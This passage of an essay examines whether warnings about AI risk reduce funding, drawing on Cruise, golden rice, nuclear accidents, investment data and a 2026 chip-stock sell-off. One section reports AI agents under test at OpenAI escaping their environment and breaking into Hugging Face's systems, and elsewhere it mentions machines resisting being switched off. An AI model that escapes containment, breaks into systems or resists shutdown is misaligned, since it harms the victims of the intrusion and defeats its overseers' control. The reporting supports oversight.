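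Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because the company had not been open with the state about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. That December General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

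This seems to be what Russell has in mind, with one badly handled accident ending a company's chance to provide safer cars. But money was also a problem, as it was with nuclear power. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars before the crash, and General Motors might have given up anyway. The cover-up also caused much of the damage, because regulators can let a company fix a software fault and return to the road only if they can trust what it tells them.

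Passengers lost much less than Cruise did, because Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, kept its permits and expanded to more cities. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas, and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the distance is too short to show much about deaths, since average American drivers would cause fewer than one fatal crash over that many miles. Waymo's cars have also made dangerous mistakes, such as driving past stopped school buses. Still, the record is good evidence that driverless cars can prevent injuries, the benefit that Etzioni and Zuckerberg accused people worried about AI of forgetting.

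After Chernobyl, people blamed the whole nuclear industry, even though most other reactors had a different design. California punished only Cruise after its crash and let its main competitor keep operating. One reason may be that robotaxis have frequent small accidents, so a regulator can compare companies' safety records, while meltdowns are too rare to compare utilities that way.

### Golden rice

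Golden rice fits Pinker's argument, because fear delayed a technology that had hurt nobody. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues described a rice plant they had engineered to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year from vitamin A deficiency, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Supporters hoped that poor families could get the vitamin from a food they already ate every day.

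Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow it. In 2024 a court revoked the permit, ruling that nobody had yet shown the rice to be safe enough. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had already lost about 1.4 million years of life because of the delay.

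That estimate assumes the rice was ready, and for much of the time it was not. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that a child would have needed to eat an implausible amount of rice. In 2005 researchers published a version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene. They then had to breed the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow, and some of the early lines gave poor yields. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that these failures, rather than the activists, caused most of the delay. Meanwhile, several governments reduced vitamin A deficiency with capsules and fortified food.

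Stone and Glover's explanation is convincing for the early years, but it does not cover the period after 2021, when a Philippine court blocked a variety that the country's regulators had approved. Strict rules for engineered crops probably also slowed the breeding, since every field trial needed a permit. So fear can delay benefits without an accident, but campaigners who blame it for the whole 1.4 million are including losses caused by ordinary technical problems.

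### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They also reached systems at other companies.

In August OpenAI published a technical report on what had gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from tests. OpenAI learned of the breach only when Hugging Face wrote about it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. So preventing this accident would have taken fairly little effort, since somebody only had to take the earlier escapes seriously.

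The incident changed company policy more than earlier warnings had. Amodei cited it when he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. He disclosed that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. He also estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Public debate shifted too. People on both sides could now argue about an event instead of a thought experiment, and the head of Hugging Face asked for much more openness about such failures.

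Pinker would expect developers to learn from a small accident like this one, but the nuclear industry had a similar chance with Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. Operators improved their procedures afterwards. According to the 1987 IAEA bulletin, by early 1986 the world's reactors had run for more than 3,500 reactor-years without a fatal accident, and the industry hoped that reaching 4,000 would let people forget Three Mile Island. Chernobyl exploded that April. The lessons had not reached the people who needed them in the Soviet Union, which kept its own reactor accidents secret.

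### What early precautions are worth

If fear after an accident does more damage than the accident itself, early precautions are worth more than the direct harm they prevent. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 100, and a moderate accident would do direct harm of 1 but frighten people into giving up benefits worth 40. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident from 20 to 10 percent saves, on average, 0.1 in direct harm and 4 in benefits. A company that counted only the direct harm would refuse to pay 2 for the precaution, although it is worth 4.1.

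A precaution can backfire. With the same numbers, if its warnings raise the chance of a panic without any accident by ten percentage points, they reduce the expected benefits by 4 and cancel almost the whole gain. A rule that delays a useful product for years can easily reduce the benefits by more than 4.1 by itself. This is the strongest version of Pinker's worry, and golden rice is evidence that it is realistic. In nuclear power, however, the largest known wave of fear followed a real explosion, and the best way to prevent that fear would have been to prevent the explosion.

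A single company also has too little reason to prevent a panic, because its competitors share the loss. If ten companies had equal stakes in the 40, each would lose only 4, and would value the precaution at about 0.4 plus whatever share of the direct harm it had to pay for. Companies that want to keep the public's trust therefore have a commercial reason to support safety rules that bind every company, including their most careless competitor.

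The timing of those rules matters because adding a safety feature to a design usually costs less than adding it to a half-built plant. The American nuclear industry suffered from requirements that kept changing during construction. For AI, this is a reason to settle early what a developer must show before it trains or releases a model. The rules should also specify what evidence would be enough, because a developer who can never satisfy a regulator is in the same position as the Philippine rice breeders.

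People can often reverse a mistake made out of fear. In 2024 Japan restarted two reactors that had been idle since 2011, though 19 others were still out of service at the end of the year. The deaths from dirtier air in the meantime can't be reversed. An accident with AI might be like Chernobyl, in which case the reaction could easily do more harm than the accident. If it killed everyone, the accident would account for the whole loss, because nobody would be left to react.

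## The claim that talk of risk cuts funding

Pinker worries that fear will keep people from getting the benefits of AI. The funding objection is a narrower version of this worry, that frightened politicians, voters or investors will stop paying for AI research. Robert Atkinson, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made this objection openly in 2015, on a panel that included Russell.

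### The 2015 panel

ITIF held the discussion, titled "Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?", in Washington on June 30. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists the other panelists as Soares, Veloso and the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin. Atkinson expected AI to cure diseases and relieve poverty, and InsideSources reports that he wanted to double or even triple AI research. He agreed that people should already be working on safety precautions. But according to McQuinn, he warned that too much talk of "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or create a backlash that would halt progress.

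He then rebuked the other panelists for past statements that he thought "suggest to the media that we could all die". Soares answered that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would be a very big deal. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Soares also said that nobody was calling for AI research to stop. He complained that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars went into making machines more capable each year, and very little into making them do what people want.

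Despite the rebuke, Atkinson and Soares both supported AI research and wanted some of it to be about safety. They disagreed about whether a researcher who thinks everyone could die should say so to politicians and reporters. Gentler wording doesn't help much, because the statement is alarming however calmly a researcher says it. Researchers also can't control how the press presents them. Soares said he found it really hard to appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

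### The Luddite Award

That December, ITIF nominated "alarmists" about AI for its annual Luddite Award, alongside nine others, such as states that had banned red light cameras. IBTimes UK (2015) quotes ITIF's complaint that the alarmists' scenarios make it harder for people "to support more funding for AI research". The alarmists won with 27 percent of a public vote. When it announced the result, ITIF (2016) warned that panic could discourage private investment as well as public funding. Atkinson conceded that Musk and Hawking, who were among the winners, were not Luddites, and that hardly anyone did more than Musk to advance AI research, including research on safety.

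ITIF's argument had also changed since June. Atkinson had told the panel that safety work should begin, but in the nomination ITIF said it was premature to worry and that it "should not be debatable" that fully autonomous AI was a long way off. The funding objection depends heavily on this denial that the danger is close. If the danger is remote, any funding the field loses because of a warning is a pure loss, but some lost funding may be justified if the danger is close and the warning helps people deal with it.

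Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied three days after the nominations, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. (Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute.) They wrote that they wanted to keep AI research going by keeping AI beneficial, and that AI investment had reached a record while the debate about risk heated up. They accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should "hide potential risks to humanity" to avoid any danger of losing funding.

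This accusation goes somewhat beyond what Atkinson said, since he had not asked anyone to conceal a finding. But he had rebuked people for suggesting to politicians that everyone could die. A researcher who believes that could not have said so in any way Atkinson would have accepted, so in practice he was asking such researchers to keep quiet.

Russell and Tegmark also pointed out that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without harming their own fields. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the ban left chemists' ordinary work alone, since most of them didn't want to make weapons. Russell's warning is about the goal that AI researchers have always pursued.

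In WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing*, the writer Julie Wittes Schlack accused Atkinson of trying to shut down discussion. She also argued that doubts about nuclear power kept scientists working on renewable energy while utilities were building reactors. If she is right, worry about one technology can move research money to another instead of eliminating it.

### Pressure in private

Atkinson made his case in public, where others could answer it, but the senior researchers in Yampolskiy's account, who feared for the field's funding, privately contacted the people who wrote the paper on AI built to do harm. Yampolskiy thinks the paper disturbed them because its argument was hard to dismiss. He does not name the researchers or say what they asked for, so his account is evidence that some influential people had this worry, but gives little indication of how many. One of the objections he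 left for later analysis is "I don't want to make important AI researchers angry at me", which suggests that junior researchers may keep quiet even if nobody contacts them.

Safety can be a better reason than funding to keep quiet about a paper like that. If a detailed account of how to build a harmful system might help somebody build one, withholding the details would reduce the danger, whereas keeping quiet to protect a budget doesn't.

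Russell suspects that defensiveness also explains why a report by prominent AI researchers said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He calls this urge to defend AI against what look like attacks "tribalism". He finds the report's claim a strange defence because it predicts that the field will fail, a prediction that is also unlikely to help raise money.

### Huang and Ng in 2026

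Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is the most prominent person to make this objection. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he said that when 90 percent of the messaging is about the end of the world, "we're scaring people from making investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. PC Gamer reports that he also granted that the pessimists were saying many sensible things. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said he was surprised by how much influence "doomers" had in Washington. AI was becoming less popular in American polls, and he feared that the country would adopt it too slowly and fall behind, as he thinks Europe did in the last industrial revolution.

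By July Huang was saying that the warnings had served their purpose and that it was time for a different conversation, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026). In September he also argued that young people might skip college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*.

Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it would be among the first to lose revenue if they spent less. That is a reason to check Huang's claims, but it does not make them false. He also distrusts the motives of those who warn about AI risk. He told Stratechery that doom talk "helps them with their fundraising" and sometimes helps them get favourable regulations. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* agrees that AI companies use large-scale risks as marketing, because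 danger makes a product sound powerful.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same talk scares investors away. Both could be true if frightened investors moved their money from other companies to the ones issuing the warnings. But then the warnings would mostly change who gets the money, and total funding might hardly fall.

Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, has a related fear that alarm about AI will produce bad laws (*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, 2026). He also fears that one American state's law could hold back AI development across the country. He cites nuclear power as a precedent.

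### From a warning to a lost benefit

The objection holds only if three claims are all true: warnings frighten people, frightened people give AI less money and support, and less money leads to fewer benefits and less safety research.

Ng himself cites evidence against the claim about fear, a large study in which a British group tested messages meant to turn people against AI. The message that AI will cause human extinction largely failed. Messages about AI in warfare and about the environment did better, and messages about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. So AI may be losing popularity for reasons that have little to do with talk of extinction. Warnings about AI in warfare are closer to the subject, since they concern misuse, but few people would want researchers to keep quiet about that danger.

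Whether fear reduces funding depends on who is paying. In 2015 Atkinson was thinking partly of government grants, which politicians can cut when voters are worried, but private investors may react differently. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked financial analysts about this in September, days after people inside Anthropic had warned that AI could destroy humanity. Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P said that investors were not asking whether a company would end civilization. Peck adds that the warnings may even increase AI sales, because companies and governments that fear powerful AI will feel they have to buy AI to defend themselves.

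One investor, Paul Kedrosky, told her that opinions varied widely, and that some people expected doom talk to backfire by prompting the White House to take a share of the company. Another, Mark Malek, worried much more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. These are only a few people's impressions from a single week, but they suggest that investors fear accidents and politicians more than predictions of doom. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protests Against Data Centers Are Now Threatening $130 Billion of Big Tech's Crucial Investments* that local opposition can also put money at risk, though people can object to a data centre next door without believing that AI is dangerous.

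Huang's claim that less investment means less safety is partly right. He told Stratechery that AI models used to make up a lot of answers, and developers reduced this by teaching them to reason and look things up. Ordinary investment in better products paid for that improvement. But a model that makes fewer mistakes is not necessarily easier to control. In Russell's argument about the off switch, a machine resists being switched off because it plans well, so a more competent machine could be harder to stop.

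Safety research aimed directly at control gets only a small part of the money, so a slight increase in its share could leave it with more even if the total fell. Suppose it receives a share s of all AI spending, and warnings cut the total by a fraction f. Safety research still ends up with more money if its share rises above s/(1 − f). To use invented figures, a share that starts at 1 percent would have to rise above 1.25 percent if the total fell by 20 percent, or above 2 percent if the total fell by half. If the warnings frightened funders without interesting any of them in safety, the share would stay the same and safety research would lose money along with everything else.

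### Exaggerated warnings

A stronger version of the objection holds that people should warn about real dangers, but that exaggerated warnings do damage that careful ones would not. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accepts that AI systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue about them reasonably, but it objects to "fear appeals and threat inflation". Huang told Stratechery that genuine concern is different from "creating rhetoric that scares people". Ng says he respects anyone who sincerely believes that AI may cause extinction, but objects to organizations that survey the public to find out which message works best.

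Exaggeration can do harm even when the danger is real. For the project with benefits of 100, a possible loss of 1,000 and a 2 percent chance of disaster, halving that chance is worth 11. People told that the chance is 20 percent would think halving it was worth 110, and might support a rule that cost more than the project's total benefits. Exaggeration can also reduce trust. Huang calls the doomers' track record "literally horrible", and if the public agrees, it may ignore a later warning that is correct.

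It is hard to decide which warnings are exaggerated. When the interviewer Ezra Klein mentioned the estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science". Hinton more or less agrees, since he told CNN that such estimates are a "wild guess", but presenting a figure as a guess is not exaggerating. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang himself told CBS there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. Nobody has measured that either, and it can mislead people just as badly. If people believed the risk in the example was zero, they would refuse to pay 5 for a precaution worth 11.

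So a critic usually can't call a warning exaggerated without taking a view on how large the danger is, the question the funding objection was supposed to leave aside. Ng's complaint is most convincing about faults that a critic can identify without judging the size of the danger, such as presenting a guess as a measurement or choosing a message because it polls well.

Critics can also be careless about whom they accuse. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei said on a podcast in July 2025, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer." His interviews at the time combined warnings about AI with large promises for its use in medicine. If critics apply the "doomer" label to careful and careless people alike, people gain little by being careful.

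Even a careful warning can cause a backlash. Berg's 1974 letter about recombinant DNA research was very measured, but members of Congress still tried, without success, to impose stricter controls on the research.

### What keeping quiet would cost

The size of a budget is not evidence for or against a danger. But this doesn't answer Ng's and Huang's request for more careful warnings, because someone can accept that a danger is real and still describe it badly.

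Another reply is that safety research can't attract funding unless people can talk about the risks it addresses. In February 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out, Russell told the charitable funder Open Philanthropy that there was little research on AI risk, and that a new centre at Cambridge hoped to interest more people and agencies in funding it. By the end of 2015, Russell and Tegmark could cite $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation. Musk, at least, was both a funder and one of the people whose warnings ITIF condemned.

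Atkinson could answer that researchers might have approached Musk privately. That could work with a few rich donors, but not with public money, which officials have to justify openly, or with students, who can't choose to work on a problem they have never heard of. This reply is a strong argument against staying silent about risk, but it isn't a reason to exaggerate, unless careful warnings attract too little attention to raise any money.

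Silence may also lose the field more support in the end. Russell and Tegmark argued that if researchers did not prepare, failures like the "Flash Crash", a sudden stock market plunge, could reduce confidence in AI and slow research. Suppose a public warning loses the field 5 units of support but halves the chance of an accident from 20 to 10 percent. If an accident would lose it 40 units, the expected loss is 5 + 4 = 9 units with the warning and 8 with silence. But people may be angrier if they learn that researchers knew of the danger and kept quiet. If an accident after silence would lose 60 units instead, the expected loss from silence rises to 12. Cruise's experience makes this larger loss plausible, since California suspended the company's permits partly because it had not been open about what its car did.

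The calculation holds only if a warning leads somebody to take precautions. If nobody acts on it, the field loses funding because of the warning and has the accident anyway. A company that overstates a danger can also lose trust, so this reply doesn't justify exaggeration either.

The last reply is that people who may be harmed by AI have a right to know what its developers think the risks are. Funders have a similar right. If learning of a danger would lead a donor or legislature to withdraw funding, a researcher who hides it is taking their money under false pretences. And if the public knows that worried researchers keep quiet to protect their grants, it learns nothing when a researcher says they aren't worried.

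Russell told NDTV that Amodei was the only head of an AI company who had publicly stated such grave risks, but that others had told him similar things in private. One of them thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. If Russell's account is right, that person expected many people to be hurt before governments acted and was not telling the public. It is hard to see how protecting investment could justify keeping quiet about this.

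The duty to tell the public honestly about the danger includes a duty to say how weak the evidence is, so this is the only reply that supports the stronger version of the objection rather than just failing to answer it. Arkin thought that researchers should not make these judgments alone. "We are an arrogant crew", he told the 2015 panel. He later suggested to FedScoop that scientists applying to the National Science Foundation for AI grants should explain the social implications of their work, without an ethics panel reviewing what they wrote. That would inform the people paying for the research without alarming anyone, but it would not reach companies that raise their money elsewhere.

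## What happened to AI funding as the warnings spread

In 2015 Atkinson warned that doomsday talk could reduce funding for AI research. Such talk has since become much more common, and some of it now comes from the heads of AI companies. Over the same period, annual investment in AI companies has grown more than twentyfold.

### Investment since 2013

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives yearly totals for corporate investment in AI. These cover mergers, minority stakes, public share offerings and private investment such as venture capital. The table also shows private investment separately from 2017 onwards. The counts of newly funded companies up to 2024 come from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a summary of the previous AI Index report by the bank MUFG.

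| Year | Corporate investment ($ billion) | Private investment ($ billion) | Newly funded companies | Warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 14.6 | – | 495 | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | – | 568 | *Superintelligence*; Musk and Hawking |
| 2015 | 25.4 | – | 572 | The "alarmists" of the Luddite Award |
| 2016 | 33.8 | – | 712 | |
| 2017 | 53.7 | 25.7 | 983 | |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 43.1 | 1,234 | |
| 2019 | 103.3 | 58.2 | 1,198 | |
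| 2020 | 221.9 | 73.8 | 1,406 | |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | 1,876 | |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | 1,601 | |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | 1,891 | Open letters in March and May |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | 2,049 | |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 3,499 | |
| 2026 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Calls for pacing from September |

Corporate investment in AI grew by 31 percent in 2014, 34 percent in 2015 and 33 percent in 2016, so the first wave of warnings had no visible effect on it. The number of newly funded companies stalled in 2015 but rose by 24 percent in 2016.

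Private investment in AI had its only long fall between 2021 and 2023. Most of the fall came in 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates and investors were pulling back from young companies of all kinds. In March 2023, after most of the fall had happened, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. In May, leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Private investment then rose by 45 percent in 2024 and by 127.5 percent in 2025.

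These figures are rough. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) put private investment in 2020 at about $42 billion, while the latest edition puts it at $74 billion. The 2021 report also found that the number of newly funded companies had been falling since 2017, but in the newer counts that number mostly rises over the same years. Revisions like these could explain a dip of a few percent, but a fortyfold increase since 2013 is far too large to come from them.

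Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) explains that the private figures exclude public funding, publicly traded companies, and companies' spending on their own research and data centres, and that one very large deal can distort a year's total. The lack of public funding is a serious omission here because Atkinson was worried partly about government grants.

### Anthropic's accounts

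Anthropic is a useful case because Amodei is one of the people giving the warnings. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's November filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further payments for compute.

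Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute, and said that lower prices had cost it about $600 million in revenue growth. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12, 18 days before the quarter ended, so these results are little evidence of its effect either way. The November share offering is better evidence, because investors put more than $81 billion into Anthropic two months after its chief executive had publicly warned how dangerous he thought the technology was.

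### Money for safety research

No data series on safety research funding is as regular as Stanford's. In 2015 there were two large gifts, $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Averaged over the years they were meant to cover, they provided roughly $5 million a year, or about 0.02 percent of corporate investment in AI in 2015. By 2024 philanthropists were giving roughly $100 million a year, about 0.04 percent of corporate investment. Safety's share had perhaps doubled but remained very small. Corporate investment then more than doubled in 2025, so philanthropic funding would have had to do the same to keep its share.

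Governments have also begun to fund AI safety work. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023, a month after the first open letter, and the taskforce grew into what is now the AI Security Institute. AI companies probably spend more on safety than donors do, but they don't publish comparable figures, and it is often unclear whether a piece of work makes a model safer or just better. Much more could come from people who work at these companies. Anthropic recorded $2 billion of charges in one quarter for matching its employees' donations. If a twentieth of that sum went to safety research, it would equal all philanthropic funding for the field in 2024.

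Growth in funding for safety research is easier to attribute to warnings than any change in AI investment as a whole, since few people fund such research unless they have heard of a danger.

### What the totals leave open

Rising investment refutes the strong form of the funding objection, that warnings stop the money from coming in, but AI might still have received even more without them. Measuring the effect of the warnings would require knowing how much would have been invested if nobody had given them.

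If private investment in 2025 would have been $400 billion without the warnings, then they cost the field about $55 billion, and the table above would look the same. Only very large effects can be ruled out with any confidence. For example, if the warnings had halved investment, the total without them would have been $689 billion, four and a half times the 2024 figure, which is hard to believe.

More investment can also lead to more warnings, because it produces more capable models, which give people more to warn about. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably increased both investment and alarm. If so, the two would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

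### The September sell-off

Share prices give more direct evidence, because traders react within hours, which leaves less time for other causes to affect prices. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, and Altman and Musk backed him before markets opened on Monday, September 14.

Chip stocks fell in Asia and the United States. According to iFeng's *US tech leaders call for slower AI development* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's, SK Hynix lost more than 6 percent in South Korea and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10 percent in Japan. In New York that morning, a widely used index of semiconductor stocks was down almost 6 percent. But *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the two groups might diverge because, if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could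 stop building data centres and collect the profits from the ones they had, which would help them but hurt their chip suppliers.

The sell-off was a reaction to the prospect of a slowdown more than to fear of extinction. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger had given his estimate of more than 10 percent during the week before, but the sell-off came only after company heads proposed to slow down. Traders also bought Microsoft, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought that AI was about to kill everyone or that customers would refuse to use it. So the episode supports a narrower claim than Huang's: calls for a slowdown can hurt companies that sell chips, including his own.

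Even that effect is hard to isolate. Roytburg notes that oil had passed $108 a barrel, ten-year government bond yields had touched 5 percent, and markets expected interest rates to rise the same week. The losses were also brief. AMD's shares were up about 3.5 percent early on Tuesday, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). Dong's *From ICU to KTV*, a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's figures, reports that the Nasdaq 100 lost 1.5 percent, or more than $600 billion, over the two days. By September 25 it had gained $3 trillion from its low and reached a record, helped by a popular new assistant from Meta.

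Chip stocks have had worse weeks for duller reasons:

| When | What fell | What observers blamed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | Nvidia, by 17 percent in a day | A cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek |
| Early July 2026 | The semiconductor index, by 12 percent in two sessions | Investors moving into software |
| September 14, 2026 | The semiconductor index, by almost 6 percent in a morning | Calls for a slowdown, oil and interest rates |
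| Mid-October 2026 | The Nasdaq, in its worst week since late June | Interest rates and the cost of AI |

The July figure comes from Constantin's *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (2026), and the October figure from The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026). If warnings frighten investors, the effect is small compared with their usual worries about costs and competition. Share prices also only roughly track funding. The Chinese developer Z.AI raised another $5 billion on the same weekend that Amodei called for a slowdown.

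### What caused the AI winters

The record suggests that broken promises, rather than fear, caused the AI winters, the periods when funding collapsed. People who want to keep quiet about risk sometimes cite these winters, but the rise in funding over the last decade is more reassuring if fear didn't cause them.

The best-known case is from Britain. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic work on AI, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. In his report, published in 1973, he concluded that researchers had not "produced the major impact that was then promised" in any part of AI. His main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step must consider a hundred sequences for a two-step plan but ten billion for a ten-step one, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real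 ones. Britain then cut its support for AI research at all but a few universities.

American funders had similar complaints. In 1966 a government committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of its funding disappeared. In the early 1970s Congress pressed the Defense Department to pay only for research with a clear military use, and its research agency dropped AI projects that had fallen short, including one on understanding speech. The second winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and found them costly to maintain and prone to mistakes in unusual cases. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed at about the same time, because ordinary computers had become good enough to replace them.

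These funders all withdrew because they thought AI did not work, not because it seemed too dangerous, although Wiener and others had published warnings years before.

A warning could still contribute to an AI winter, because saying that machines will soon be powerful enough to take over is also a forecast of how capable they will be. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, a timescale he later disputed. In the same article he mused that computers might one day keep people as pets. Any funders who put money into AI because of such talk would have been disappointed by 1978. In 2026 another winter for that reason looks unlikely, because AI systems do so much of what their makers promised.

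### Whether warnings are advertising

Huang has also made the opposite charge, that talk of extinction brings money in. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that the doomsday narrative feeds a race between countries, encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay written in reply, quotes the editorial's verdict that such narratives "are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a harsher version of the charge, that worry about existential risk in rich countries intensifies investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer ones.

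Some evidence suggests that warnings about AI risk need not cut funding. Anthropic has issued some of the gravest warnings in the industry and has also been among its fastest-growing companies. Generative AI, which produces text and images, attracted $25.2 billion in investment in 2023, nearly eight times as much as the year before, while the two open letters about AI risk were in the news.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look at this jump in investment and find no evidence that the warnings caused it. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They also point out that companies in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to American regulators that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from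 reporting safety risks, which would be strange behaviour for a company that wanted to advertise them. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the first open letter, so he is not a neutral judge.)

The charge also doesn't fit many of the people who give warnings. Russell and Bostrom do not sell AI, Hinton left Google in order to speak freely, and Coxon gave up his job. It fits company heads better. One way to judge them is by what they risk losing when they give a warning. An interview about doom carries no such risk and may attract customers. A company can lose money by postponing a training run, as Anthropic did in November, or by asking for a law that could block its own products, so these steps are less likely to be advertising. Luria applied a similar standard in September, when he told Roytburg that the laboratories were not slowing down until they said they had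 stopped training.

A warning can be good marketing and also be true. For example, an honest engineer who reports that a new explosive is dangerously strong will interest some buyers. The funding objection depends on how warnings affect total AI funding, and nobody has shown that they change it much in either direction.

### The backlash against AI

Americans have become more wary of AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said they were more concerned than excited about it was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. The rise came within a year of ChatGPT's release, which was also the year of the open letters, so the polls alone can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product. The warnings continued after 2023, but the share did not rise further in the next two years.

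The backlash has cost companies most where they want to build data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed by opponents between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. By 2026, Wilkins reported, protests threatened $130 billion of investment. Residents complain mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and home values. In November 2025 voters in Georgia, where data centres have multiplied, replaced two members of the commission that sets electricity rates, after a campaign about power costs.

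Tests of messages support the same conclusion. The British study that Ng cites found that the extinction message largely failed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found something similar. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Most of the researchers work for campaigning organizations, which have a practical reason to find out what moves people but also their own strategy to defend.

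So the largest visible threat to AI investment from public opinion comes from complaints that have little to do with AI risk. Lowering electricity bills would protect the industry's funding more than silencing Russell would. The warnings might add slightly to these complaints, since a person who has heard that AI could kill everyone may be more likely to object to a data centre, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

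Huang's fear that Americans will adopt AI too slowly has some support. Stanford HAI found that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But it ranked the United States 24th among countries, with 28.3 percent adoption, compared with 61 percent in Singapore. Warnings about extinction circulate in Singapore too, so they cannot easily explain the difference.

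### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

People who study the harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, disinformation and invasions of privacy, have a different complaint. They say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from these harms. Their complaint is also a deflection in Russell's sense.

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

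- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies direct discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

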